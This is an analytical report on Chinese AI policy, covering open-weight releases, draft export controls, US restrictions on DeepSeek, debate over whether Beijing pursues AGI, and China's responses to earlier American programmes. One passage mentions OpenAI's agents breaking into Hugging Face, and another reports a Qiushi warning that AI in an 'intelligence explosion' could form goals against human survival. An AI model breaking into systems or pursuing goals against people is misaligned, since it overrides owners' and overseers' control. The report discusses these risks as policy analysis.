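The companies seem to have chosen openness before the state did. Loke traces Beijing's interest in open innovation to the 2018 American sanctions on the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei, which persuaded the leadership to build core technologies at home while keeping its links to foreign research. But she thinks the strength of DeepSeek's V3, released in late 2024, led officials and their advisers to put openness at the centre of China's AI policy. The State Council then endorsed open source in its AI+ opinions of August 2025. In July 2026 Xi Jinping restated the commitment in his keynote at the Shanghai conference, the most authoritative endorsement so far.

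Local governments also reward openness, though not by much. Hangzhou pays companies 1 million yuan (about $150,000) for making a model open source, according to *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* in American Affairs. The city pays five times as much for products with uses in manufacturing and heavy industry. Neither sum would sway a company training a frontier model, but the difference fits the national policy emphasis on spreading AI through the economy.

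The state also has reasons to favour open models that do not depend on whether a laboratory makes money. Open models spread AI faster at home and help Chinese chipmakers, who can tune their hardware to a published model. At the Shanghai conference, several chipmakers labelled their clusters as ready for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. Schaefer sees a rare chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology while they have no cheap, open American alternative.

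The joint congressional report goes further and calls open-weight distribution a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence, backed by state policy and capital. The report was written to argue for an American alternative, which was a reason to stress the threat. Still, a government can adopt as its strategy a practice that companies began for their own purposes. A company with purely commercial motives will stop releasing open models once that is no longer profitable, whereas the state could pay it to continue or order it to stop while openness was still profitable.

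### Encircling the cities from the countryside

Di Dongsheng's *China's AI Strategy* (September 2025) makes the boldest case for paying for open models. Di is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing and has frequent contact with officials at the NDRC, the planning ministry behind AI+, but his essay is advice to the government rather than official policy. He borrows a phrase from Mao Zedong, who built up Communist strength in the countryside during the civil war before attacking the cities. In Di's version, China gives open models to the rest of the world, wins over developers and poorer countries, and so prevents American companies from turning their lead into a monopoly.

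He divides the competition into computing power, algorithms and data. He thinks the two countries have reached a stalemate on computing power, but expects China to go on the offensive in chips within five years while a shortage of electricity holds America back. In algorithms, he thinks America has fewer but better researchers and China has a much larger pool. He thinks data and cash flow may decide the competition. More than six billion people live outside both countries, and he argues that the AI that learns from their data and earns money from them will improve fastest. He therefore wants China to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get its AI adopted everywhere, "even at a loss if necessary". He compares this to the way Chinese factories brought down the world price of manufactured goods.

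The plan has a gap, because free weights let people avoid the services it relies on. The data and cash flow that Di wants come from people who use services on Chinese servers. A firm in Brazil that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers sends China neither. Open models may still lead some users to buy Chinese services, because the models make the services familiar and buying them is more convenient. But then open models serve only as advertising, and the competition depends on who can sell cheap computing, for which China is short of chips.

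The comparison with manufacturing is also doubtful. A customer who has built a factory around Chinese machines cannot change supplier quickly, but a software firm can often replace one model with another by altering a few settings and rerunning its tests. The chairmen behind the joint congressional report make a similar comparison with Huawei. American carriers kept buying its cheap equipment after a warning in 2012, and removing it later cost billions. A model would be as hard to remove only if a firm had built a great deal around it.

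Di's advice also depends on AI improving gradually. He thinks the leap to superintelligence that American companies hope for may never come. He expects speculation in AI to reach a frenzy between 2026 and 2030, and the bubble then to burst. If a single laboratory did make such a leap, a large share of the market in poorer countries would be little compensation.

He also overestimates the companies' unity. He writes that Chinese developers all choose open source, but Alibaba has since disproved this. He wants China to export even military AI systems, but in October 2026 the government proposed to prohibit the export of some AI made for defence.

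### Beijing's draft export controls

The proposal followed several months of reports. On 7 July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The talks covered both open and closed models, including some not yet released (Nusca, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, 2026). Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted the kind of control over dangerous models that Washington was developing with its own laboratories. The Financial Times then reported a plan to stop foreigners from downloading the best models while still letting them use those models online, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

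Yet the lab leaders in Shanghai told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models. He suggested that officials either had not yet told the labs, disagreed among themselves, or were planning something narrower than a general closure. The draft that followed best fits the last explanation.

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of controlled exports. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model met any one of three conditions:

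- **Training.** Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above this level as of 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth as many.
- **Size.** It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.
- **Rank.** It is among the world's top ten in public evaluations of performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities. The ministries named no ranking body, so they could apply this condition to almost any prominent model.

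The effect on a foreign user would depend on how the model reached him. The ministry's explanations, as reported by The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, amount to this for a model above one of the thresholds:

| Route abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Use through an app, website or online service | Outside the controls |
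| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Licence, granted automatically on registration |
| Installation on the developer's own servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Private sale or licensing of the weights to a foreign firm | Licence, with no promise of automatic approval |

The ministry said the controls were needed because criminals or other hostile groups could use the technology to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, had questioned in July whether the discussion of limits came from fear of unsafe AI or fear of losing know-how. The draft supports both interpretations, since it covers malicious code as well as chip designs. Limits would also undermine Beijing's claim to offer poorer countries an alternative to expensive American models, according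 to Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models*.

Companies have already had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives licensing model weights to foreigners as an example of such an export. On 22 October an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Five days after the comment period ended on 15 November, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a review by the law firm Akin, said that the scope of the controls was unsettled and that some details of the promised easier procedures had not been published.

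Developers have started to restrict what they release. Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, so users could not download the full version. Ding and Anderson link these steps to the draft. The link is persuasive for Tencent and Moonshot, but Alibaba was already becoming more closed before October for business reasons. It also plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, and their expense gives it another reason to withhold weights.

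### American restrictions

The US government has tried to reduce its own use of these models. The Pentagon's network agency moved to block DeepSeek in January 2025, and Congress restricted its use in intelligence systems that December. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order, dated 24 July, that requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and bars them from buying more. The order also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology, but it does not apply to the Department of Defense, according to BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies*. Homeland Security feared that sensitive data would reach China and that the models might contain security flaws.

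The first fear applies mainly to DeepSeek's own app and servers, since a model an agency runs on an isolated machine sends nothing to DeepSeek. The second applies to downloaded copies too. China's commerce ministry urged Washington to withdraw the order and use the two governments' AI dialogue instead, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026).

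Private companies remain free to use the models. As of mid-October, Zhou had found no sign that Washington had put Chinese open-model companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the firms on it. The federal order may still discourage contractors, who would have to show that nothing they sell to an agency contains DeepSeek's work. According to the joint congressional report, much of the use of Chinese models by American firms is hard to track. An American ban could shrink the market for future models, but it could not retrieve the copies already in use or stop a Chinese company from publishing the next one.

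### What open weights reveal about intentions

A government racing secretly for AGI would have good reason to keep its best laboratories from publishing their models. Every release shows American engineers the architecture of a leading Chinese model and lets them test it freely. Beijing drafted rules in October that could have stopped these releases, but it promised automatic licences instead. Loke takes the commitment to openness as an implicit rejection of an arms race in which a few months' lead decides the outcome.

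She may be giving Beijing too much credit, because a country that is behind gives up less by being open. Its published models teach the leader little and put pressure on the leader's prices. Publishing a model that was clearly the best in the world would be much stronger evidence, but no Chinese laboratory has yet faced that choice. Published weights also don't show what a laboratory is training in private. A secret project would need chips, though, and a company that took part would have fewer left for its public models, so a sudden slowdown in releases could be a sign of such a project.

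Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not cutting off the outflow of open models now but is making clear that it can. It could stop releases under its existing system by withholding registrations or licences. Foreign users would keep the weights they had, but at the present pace those models would be well behind within a year. Alibaba's closure of its best model has an ordinary commercial explanation, so it is weak evidence of a change in national policy. A commercial explanation would be much less plausible if DeepSeek, which has state shareholders and little ordinary business to protect, stopped releasing open models at the same time as several competitors.

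## How far China already pursues AGI

China's leaders mention AGI in their current five-year plan, some cities have had AGI programmes for years, and the heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all say they want to build it. The government also promotes AI in steel mills and lets laboratories give their models away, which can make it seem to have little interest in AGI. Analysts disagree about how much weight Beijing gives to the goal and whether the Chinese effort amounts to a race.

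### AGI in the Five-Year Plan

The current plan, approved in March 2026, has a short passage encouraging work on new kinds of AI, including multimodal AI (systems that handle images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI (AI that acts through a robot or another machine) and swarm intelligence (many agents working on a problem together). It also calls for researchers to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in the translation used in Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*.

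The Chinese term here is 通用人工智能, which can also mean general-purpose AI. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, resolves the ambiguity using the next sentence, where the drafters call for general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models to advance in parallel. They evidently treat AGI and general-purpose models as separate things. China also has plenty of general-purpose models already, so it would not need to explore a path to them. The drafters therefore probably meant AI beyond today's models, though they did not explain how far beyond.

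In 2017, the term 通用人工智能 was weaker evidence that China was pursuing AGI. The State Council's national AI plan that year listed "data-driven" 通用人工智能 models and theory among its research subjects, and Qian thinks readers could safely take this to mean general-purpose AI. Most working systems then did one job, such as recognising faces, so a general system was one that could do several.

The ambiguity lasted for years. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo (the Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders) stressed the development of 通用人工智能, the first time the top leadership had used the term. A couple of months later, People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, referred to the meeting and contrasted this kind of AI with specialised AI, which suggests that the leaders had meant systems able to do many tasks. The newsletter ChinaTalk recounts this in a staged debate from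 early 2025 between a "believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "sceptic". The sceptic relies on the article because Party media often clarify big announcements afterwards.

By 2026 the stronger meaning had appeared in the same newspaper. Early that year People's Daily (2026) interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In the English version, reprinted by Macau Post Daily as *Superintelligence development*, Zeng defines AGI as a tool that approaches or reaches human-level intelligence, and superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in every respect.

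Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, still translates the plan's phrase as "general-purpose AI" in DigiChina's forum on the plan. She argues that "general" in the Chinese term describes what the system can be used for, while American definitions stress its likeness to a human mind. But she also takes the word "pathways" as a sign of a longer-term goal, so the translation makes little difference to what officials are supposed to do.

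The plan's drafters gave AGI little weight, setting no target or date for it. Qian notes that AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary, and Costigan that it is missing from the 2026 government work report, which sets the year's priorities. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan, so the phrase on AGI is a very small part of what the plan says about AI. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, points out that the drafters also give leading companies more freedom to choose technical approaches in state-funded projects. That is hard to reconcile with a crash programme, in which the state would decide what to pursue.

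Permission to explore AGI is weaker evidence of a change of course than a target would have been. It still matters because universities and laboratories can now cite China's highest-ranking planning document when applying for AGI research funding.

### City and provincial programmes

Local governments were using this language well before the national planners. In May 2023 the city of Beijing issued measures that called for "exploring new paths toward AGI" through embodied and brain-inspired systems, wording close to that of the national plan nearly three years later. The city also promised to pool computing power across several clouds, build open training datasets and set up platforms for testing AGI. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, China Brief), calls the measures the first systematic policy below the national level to treat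 AGI as achievable.

The city had supported AGI research since 2020, when it helped establish the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence with backing from the science and education ministries. The institute's director is Zhu Song-chun, a computer vision specialist who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. His researchers want to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a person, and he thinks such agents should develop their own values by learning from human examples. The goal is plainly AI that resembles a human mind, so there is no translation problem here.

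Other places mostly used the term AGI (通用人工智能) for ordinary applications of AI. Anhui province had a three-year AGI plan for 2023 to 2025, and in December 2023 it co-hosted a national competition that drew more than 300 teams. Some winners could get subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up their projects in the province. Inner Mongolia held a contest with over 120 companies the same month. Both competitions were for applications, so a team could win with a useful product built on an existing model. Shanghai used the term in a sense closer to research in April 2025, when it named embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence as fields of AGI.

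ChinaTalk's sceptic adds that the details of the local policies emphasise healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars. The industry ministry had made AGI a focus of one of its funding rounds, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse, but the projects it described were for data centres with 1,024 graphics processors, far fewer than American clusters have. "AGI" in the title of a local programme is therefore poor evidence that anyone there is trying to match the human mind. The institute in Beijing is much better evidence, because the city and two ministries backed it for that purpose before ChatGPT made AGI fashionable.

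### Frontier research and diffusion as one strategy

Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at Jamestown, thinks analysts who call Chinese policy "application-first" have misunderstood its design. He says the Party relies on two "inseparable" pillars, spreading AI through the economy and making breakthroughs at the frontier. The first brings growth, income for companies and political legitimacy. The second gives China control of core technologies that Washington could otherwise deny it, and opens the way to AGI. Each helps the other, so a policy of using AI in hospitals and factories does not show that Beijing is indifferent to AGI. He cites a June 2025 industry ministry meeting where officials called for coordinated work on general and industry-specific models and for more computing infrastructure.

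This explains why Chinese documents so often contain both aims. AGI then appeared in the five-year plan, published five months after his article, which supports his claim that it was becoming an explicit policy goal. Other parts of his case are weaker. He argues that Xi Jinping's 2018 speech on AI presupposed AGI ambitions, although Xi did not use the term. He also concludes that the State Council's AI+ opinions made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but their targets are for the adoption of smart devices and agents. And he is inconsistent about 2017, first quoting 通用人工智能 (AGI) from that year's plan and later writing that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term.

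Even if Johnson is right that the two pillars depend on each other, a government that wants both may still have to choose between them when chips are scarce. His argument makes it more likely that Beijing would put more into frontier AI after an American crash programme, but we can't tell from it how much Beijing would divert from the rest of the economy.

CSET comes to a similar conclusion in a response to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre. Both had praised China for applying AI across society while American companies fixated on AGI. CSET agrees that the American approach is too narrow, but writes that China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". It finds that China is investing in several routes at once: large models like DeepSeek's, AI that imitates the brain, electronic interfaces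 that connect AI to brains, and AI in machines that learn from the real world.

The range of routes that China funds shows interest in AGI, because a government that cared only about factory software would have little reason to pay for brain-inspired AI. But it is also evidence against a crash programme already being under way. A crash programme might fund rival methods, as the Manhattan Project did with uranium and plutonium, but under one command and with a deadline. CSET instead describes parallel research programmes that scientists pursue with state support, many of which would have practical uses even if AGI never came.

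### What the laboratories say

The clearest Chinese commitments to AGI come from companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI", and in 2025 he said the company was betting on reaching it through mathematics and code, multimodal AI, and natural language. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Z.ai has pursued AGI as its long-term goal since its founding, according to Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. It defines AGI as AI that performs as well as an average person across a wide range of abilities, a practical standard that lets the company work backwards to the improvements its models need.

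In early 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, gave a commercial reason for pursuing AGI. He said that AGI would be able to do more than 80% of what people can do, and that since wages make up about half of the world's output, whoever achieved it would create the world's largest industry. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

These definitions set a lower bar than the American commissioners' 2024 standard, which covered every cognitive domain. A Chinese company could announce that it had reached AGI by its own definition while most people in Washington denied it. The companies also have reasons to exaggerate, since ambitious goals help them attract engineers, official favour and investors. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, gave one of his most quoted interviews on AGI just before the company went public.

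Other prominent figures in Chinese technology put less emphasis on AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, argues that Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human existence, while China should use AI to solve practical development problems. According to Qian, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, thinks getting AI to everyone matters more to China than the "grand narrative" of AGI. Robin Li of Baidu said that the best AI was still far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to reach it.

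The state has honoured DeepSeek without visibly adopting its goal of building AGI. Liang met Li Qiang and Xi in the weeks after the R1 model made him famous, but ChinaTalk's sceptic notes that hardware companies got the most prestigious seats at the meeting with Xi. Liang's talk with Li was supposedly about the 2025 government work report, which then promoted AI+ and the wide use of large models.

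### A route through robots

Many American researchers expect AGI to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI writes the code and runs the experiments that produce better AI. Qian finds that influential Chinese scientists more often imagine AI improving itself by acting in the physical world. In Zhang Peng's version, developers first build a "brain" that handles language, images and physical judgement, and then give it hands and feet. The machine predicts what an action will do, tries it, and uses the result to update its model. A robot that drops a cup, for example, learns something about weight and grip that it could not easily learn from text.

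Several of China's most respected scientists support some version of this. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, thinks embodied AI is crucial if machines are to understand the physical world. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who began work on embodied AI in the 1980s, expects three stages, in which language models interact with people, then agents interact with virtual worlds, and finally robots interact with the physical world. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi, thinks a machine that only processes data falls short of AGI, and that it must also sense its physical and social surroundings and adjust as it acts in them.

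They do not all agree on a method. Yao still regards large models as the foundation, DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots, and Z.ai centres its work on coding agents. They have also not yet built a machine that improves itself. Alibaba and the payments company Ant Group have released models that serve as robot "brains", and local governments have paid for training camps where hundreds of robots practise tasks, often with a person controlling them remotely. The data from these camps could improve the next model, but so far this is only groundwork.

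Qian thinks the shortage of advanced chips helped make this theory popular. If intelligence depends on physical experience, China's factories and robot makers become an advantage, and the longer timetable gives its chip industry time to catch up. The theory also fits the AI+ initiative, since a ministry can support robots because the workforce is shrinking, while the scientists who build them hope for human-level intelligence. Qian reports that state-backed laboratories interpret AI+ "creatively" to justify research aimed at AGI, so some of the spending that officials record as diffusion may pay for AGI work.

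American observers could overestimate or underestimate China's pursuit of AGI. If the scientists are right that AGI needs more than software, every robot on a Chinese production line also provides training data, and spreading AI through the economy is a way of pursuing AGI. If the American laboratories are right that software alone is enough, the robots are useful but a slow route to AGI. Qian expects that even if Beijing decided to race, it would not rush to build the kind of software intelligence that Silicon Valley has in mind.

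### Talk of self-improvement

Some Chinese laboratories are doing much the same as the American ones. In February 2026 MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80% of the new code added to its codebase. Qian cites this as an early form of recursive self-improvement at a company that its Chinese peers saw as purely commercial. The figure is the company's own and covers only the writing of code, which is one part of research. People may still choose every experiment and decide what the results mean.

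In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that is closer to a loop. It records how agents use tools on real tasks and uses the records to train the model. The researchers reported that the system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, though that count does not show how many were better than existing ones. They presented the work in terms of the government's AI+ adoption targets, and neither they nor MiniMax used the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Qian doubts that the laboratories were hiding anything, since automating coding is useful whatever one believes about AGI, but she warns that foreigners who look for American terms will miss the work.

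The vocabulary has since changed. In June SCMP's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap with Anthropic in self-improving AI. By November the heads of Chinese laboratories were discussing self-improving AI openly, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but do not yet think much about superintelligence. Z.ai's plan would be evidence of progress only if the company showed that the model had improved with little human help.

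### Whether China is racing

In the AI industry, "AGI-pilled" describes someone who expects AI to surpass humans at nearly all mental work within years and would invest heavily on that belief. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several experts long insisted China was not AGI-pilled. The Wire China has called it a misconception to infer this from Beijing's focus on deployment. Qian takes a middle position, describing Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She sees AGI in China as a movement that began among scientists and companies and has gradually gained the leadership's attention. The leadership still puts nearer problems first, such as growth and a shrinking workforce.

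Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, goes further. In testimony to a House committee in April, Chan (2026) said that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI, but that policymakers and the industry as a whole concentrate on making models efficient, getting people to use them, and building AI into physical products. Chan's flat statement is hard to reconcile with the five-year plan, published a month before he testified, unless the plan's phrase means general-purpose AI. The Brookings paper's claim is more defensible because it is about priorities.

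ChinaTalk's editors judged in early 2025 that their sceptic had a better case than their believer. The believer could cite a People's Daily article by Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi, which said the world was passing from weak to strong AI. The believer could also cite a Bank of China programme worth 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, but that money was for chips, robots, new materials and much else. China added an estimated million or more AI chips in 2024, but they were scattered among small clusters, and many were underused. The sceptic argued that investors who really believed AGI was near would have gathered those chips in one place.

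The editors said that a radical concentration of resources, together with a change in public tone, would change their view. The tone has since changed somewhat. The five-year plan includes AGI, its drafters want to explore building ultra-large computing clusters, and laboratories discuss self-improvement in public. But a cluster for many users is different from one reserved for AGI, and there is still no public sign of a national AGI project that gathers the country's chips and researchers. Chips are also scarcer relative to demand than they seemed in early 2025, so their dispersal may be weaker evidence about belief in AGI than the sceptic assumed.

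Some writers think the idea of a race is mostly American. In a later essay, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win, although evaluations consistently put its models months behind. She attributes this to anxiety, which leads people to mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and single examples for the whole industry. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, nobody had a clear answer. A writer in *American Affairs* suggests that Americans should at least consider that China's emphasis on diffusion is sincere, since they seldom judge their own country by standards the Chinese choose.

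Chinese leaders also talk about AI in competitive terms. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, and the planners write of winning the "strategic initiative". They want to come out ahead in AI as a whole, but they could want that without believing that one laboratory's breakthrough would decide the competition. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not engage in unrestrained international competition, though a government that was racing would have reason to say the same.

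Some engineers feel strongly that they are in a race. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a personal blog post in September 2026 that he expected AI to match his own specialised programming within six months to a year. He kept working because other companies would develop the technology anyway, which left him no choice but to join what he called a cruel arms race. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates the post, in which Liu also says that he especially does not want Anthropic to control AGI, and compares the danger to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He wants to make powerful AI cheap and open to everyone instead. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it. Liu is convinced that AGI is coming, but his proposal is compatible with spreading AI through the economy.

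### The Party's writing on an "intelligence explosion"

In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published an article about the risk of runaway AI. According to jacquesthibs, it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers understand the Chinese term, 智能爆发, more loosely as a burst of intelligence, which would mean rapid progress in general, but the warning about survival is serious on either reading. Matt Sheehan called the article's language the strongest on existential risk that he had seen in so authoritative an outlet.

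Officials read *Qiushi* to learn how the Party wants them to think. Xi's speeches in the journal record the leadership's position. Scholars and commentators also write for it to explain or develop that position, but ministries do not have to carry out their proposals. The November article may therefore express only the journal's own view, not a change of policy. It contained no call to slow down, and it commits no one to stop a training run, join an international limit or start a Chinese programme.

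The same publishing house had earlier published a range of views. In June, Yang Jianlei (2026), in the journal *Red Flag Manuscript*, described AI as a tool with no will or moral judgement of its own, which leaves little place for machines whose goals conflict with ours. He wanted China to stop imitating the Western habit of piling up chips and electricity, and he counted the new whole-nation system among the country's strengths in long-term, high-risk research. In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that a growing body of opinion saw loss of control as a real risk. Zhong added that the answer was by no means to refuse to develop AI, and blamed the American preference for markets over safety. Five days earlier, a commentator on the same website (2026) had explained Xi's instruction that AI should run "both fast and steadily",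 using the AI+ initiative to illustrate the fast part and not mentioning AGI.

Zeng Yi went further than any of these in his People's Daily interview, where he said it would be better to slow down a little than to rush towards superintelligence. But Zeng is a researcher, and Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has more power over policy. In a signed article in September, Chen warned that hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours, steal state secrets and attack infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*. He also feared that countries with an advantage in AI would impose technology controls and monopolise standards. These concerns could lead him to support a larger frontier effort as readily as a slower one.

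### Policy and opinion

The public statements about AGI have very different standing:

| Statement | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Explore pathways towards AGI | Five-year plan, 2026 | National policy, with no target or date |
| AI should run "both fast and steadily" | Xi, July 2026 | Direction from the top leader, without a specific measure on AGI |
| Build datasets, testing platforms and shared computing for AGI | City of Beijing, 2023 | Local policy, binding on city bodies |
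| An intelligence explosion could threaten human survival | Article in *Qiushi*, November 2026 | Authoritative commentary, not an order |
| Hostile forces could use AI against China | Chen Yixin, September 2026 | A minister's signed view |
| AGI is the company's goal | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | Company ambition |
| Better to slow down | Zeng Yi, 2026 | A scientist's opinion |

Only the first three come with the authority of the state or its leader, and none commits China to reaching AGI by a certain date or before the United States. Johnson's claim that AGI is central to Beijing's strategy and Chan's claim that policymakers are not trying to achieve it are both analysts' interpretations. The policy documents support a position between these two claims, in which the state funds AGI research and lets companies pursue it, but gives far more public attention to putting existing AI to use.

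## How China answered earlier American programmes and breakthroughs

China's leaders have been responding to American programmes and inventions since the People's Republic was founded in 1949, and their record is the closest thing to evidence of how they would respond to a US crash programme for AGI. This section covers six cases, from the atomic bomb to the Genesis Mission of November 2025. China set out to build the same thing only in the case of the bomb, and even then it built far fewer than the United States.

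### The bomb and the small arsenal

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan four years before the Communist Party took power in China. Mao Zedong called the weapon a "paper tiger". Zhao (2026) points out in *The Bomb is Back* that Stalin had talked in much the same way, and that leaders without a bomb had good reason to play it down, since showing fear would have emboldened Washington. In January 1955, a little over five years after the Party took power, Mao and his colleagues decided to build one. By then American officials had hinted at using nuclear weapons in the Korean War, and China was in a crisis with Washington over islands that Taiwan's government held. The American threat probably mattered more to the decision than the news that such a weapon was possible.

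The leadership then funded it as a crash programme. Soviet experts helped until 1959, when Nikita Khrushchev ended the assistance. Zhao writes that Mao's willingness to contemplate nuclear war had alarmed him. Chinese leaders named their effort Project 596 after the month of the Soviet decision. Although many officials wanted to stop the programme, the leadership kept funding it through the famine of the Great Leap Forward, in which at least 30 million people starved. Physicists on the programme earned several times as much as physicists elsewhere. China exploded its first device on 16 October 1964. Zhao cites reports that the programme took more than half of China's defence research budget between 1965 and 1979.

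But China did not go on to match the American arsenal. Fravel and Medeiros, in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, estimate that China had about 75 warheads ten years after its first test and perhaps 151 in 1985, when the United States had more than 20,000. Crews kept most of the missiles in caves. Before firing one, they had to roll it out, stand it upright and fill it with liquid fuel, which gave an enemy time to strike first. China had no missile that could reach Washington until the early 1980s, and ten years later it reportedly had four.

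Fravel and Medeiros attribute this mainly to the leaders' beliefs. Mao and Deng Xiaoping thought nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring a nuclear attack or resisting blackmail, and that a few weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate would be enough. The army might have argued for more, but the Cultural Revolution had left it without the expertise to do so. China had enough fissile material for a larger force but chose not to build one.

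Zhao thinks China's leaders were making the best of poverty. Mao saw little point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". Under Deng, the government did not provide enough money to ensure its one intercontinental missile could reach the American mainland.

The fissile material is only a limited point against Zhao, because warheads are of little use without missiles or submarines to carry them. Events since 2019 favour him. American officials put the arsenal at about 200 warheads that year. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute, puts it at about 620 in January 2026 and describes the growth as the fastest in the world. The Belfer Center's policy brief *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation* had forecast only a modest expansion, but China has loaded hundreds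 of missiles into new silos, which is hard to call modest. The brief's reasoning may have held up better than its forecast, because a country that wants to be sure of hitting back needs more warheads as its opponent gets better at destroying or intercepting them.

The disagreement matters for AGI. Leaders who kept the arsenal small because they thought a few bombs were enough might also settle for AI that was good but not the best. If they were just too poor to build more, they would be more likely to match an American programme once they could afford to.

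Poverty decided the timing of the satellite programme in the same years. Chinese planners began the 581 Project in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and hoped to orbit a satellite before October 1959. According to a list of Chinese technology programmes in NBR (2024), they paused the project in January 1959 to gain experience with small research rockets, and revived it in 1965. The satellite flew in 1970. China can therefore shelve an announced copy of a foreign programme within months and still complete it a decade later.

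### The Strategic Defense Initiative and the 863 Programme

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for shooting down ballistic missiles in flight, partly from space. It needed lasers, sensors and very fast computers, all of which had civilian uses. Europe and Japan were starting large technology programmes around the same time, and some Chinese scientists feared that China would fall behind in every field at once.

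Their warning took three years to reach Deng. On 3 March 1986, Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun wrote to him privately. All four were veterans of the weapons programmes, yet they complained that decades of concentrating on the military had crippled civilian science, according to RealClearWorld's *China's Green Energy Manhattan Project* (2009). Within two days, Deng wrote on the letter, "Action must be taken on this now." Officials spent the next eight months working out what to do, and launched the programme that November.

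They called it the 863 Programme, after the year and month of the letter. China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* describes seven fields, including biology, space, lasers, automation, information technology and new energy. The planners' slogan was "limited goals", and they gave civilian work priority over military work. They did not start a missile shield. China had tried to develop one under Mao and had given up in 1980, and it did not announce a successful missile interception until 2010.

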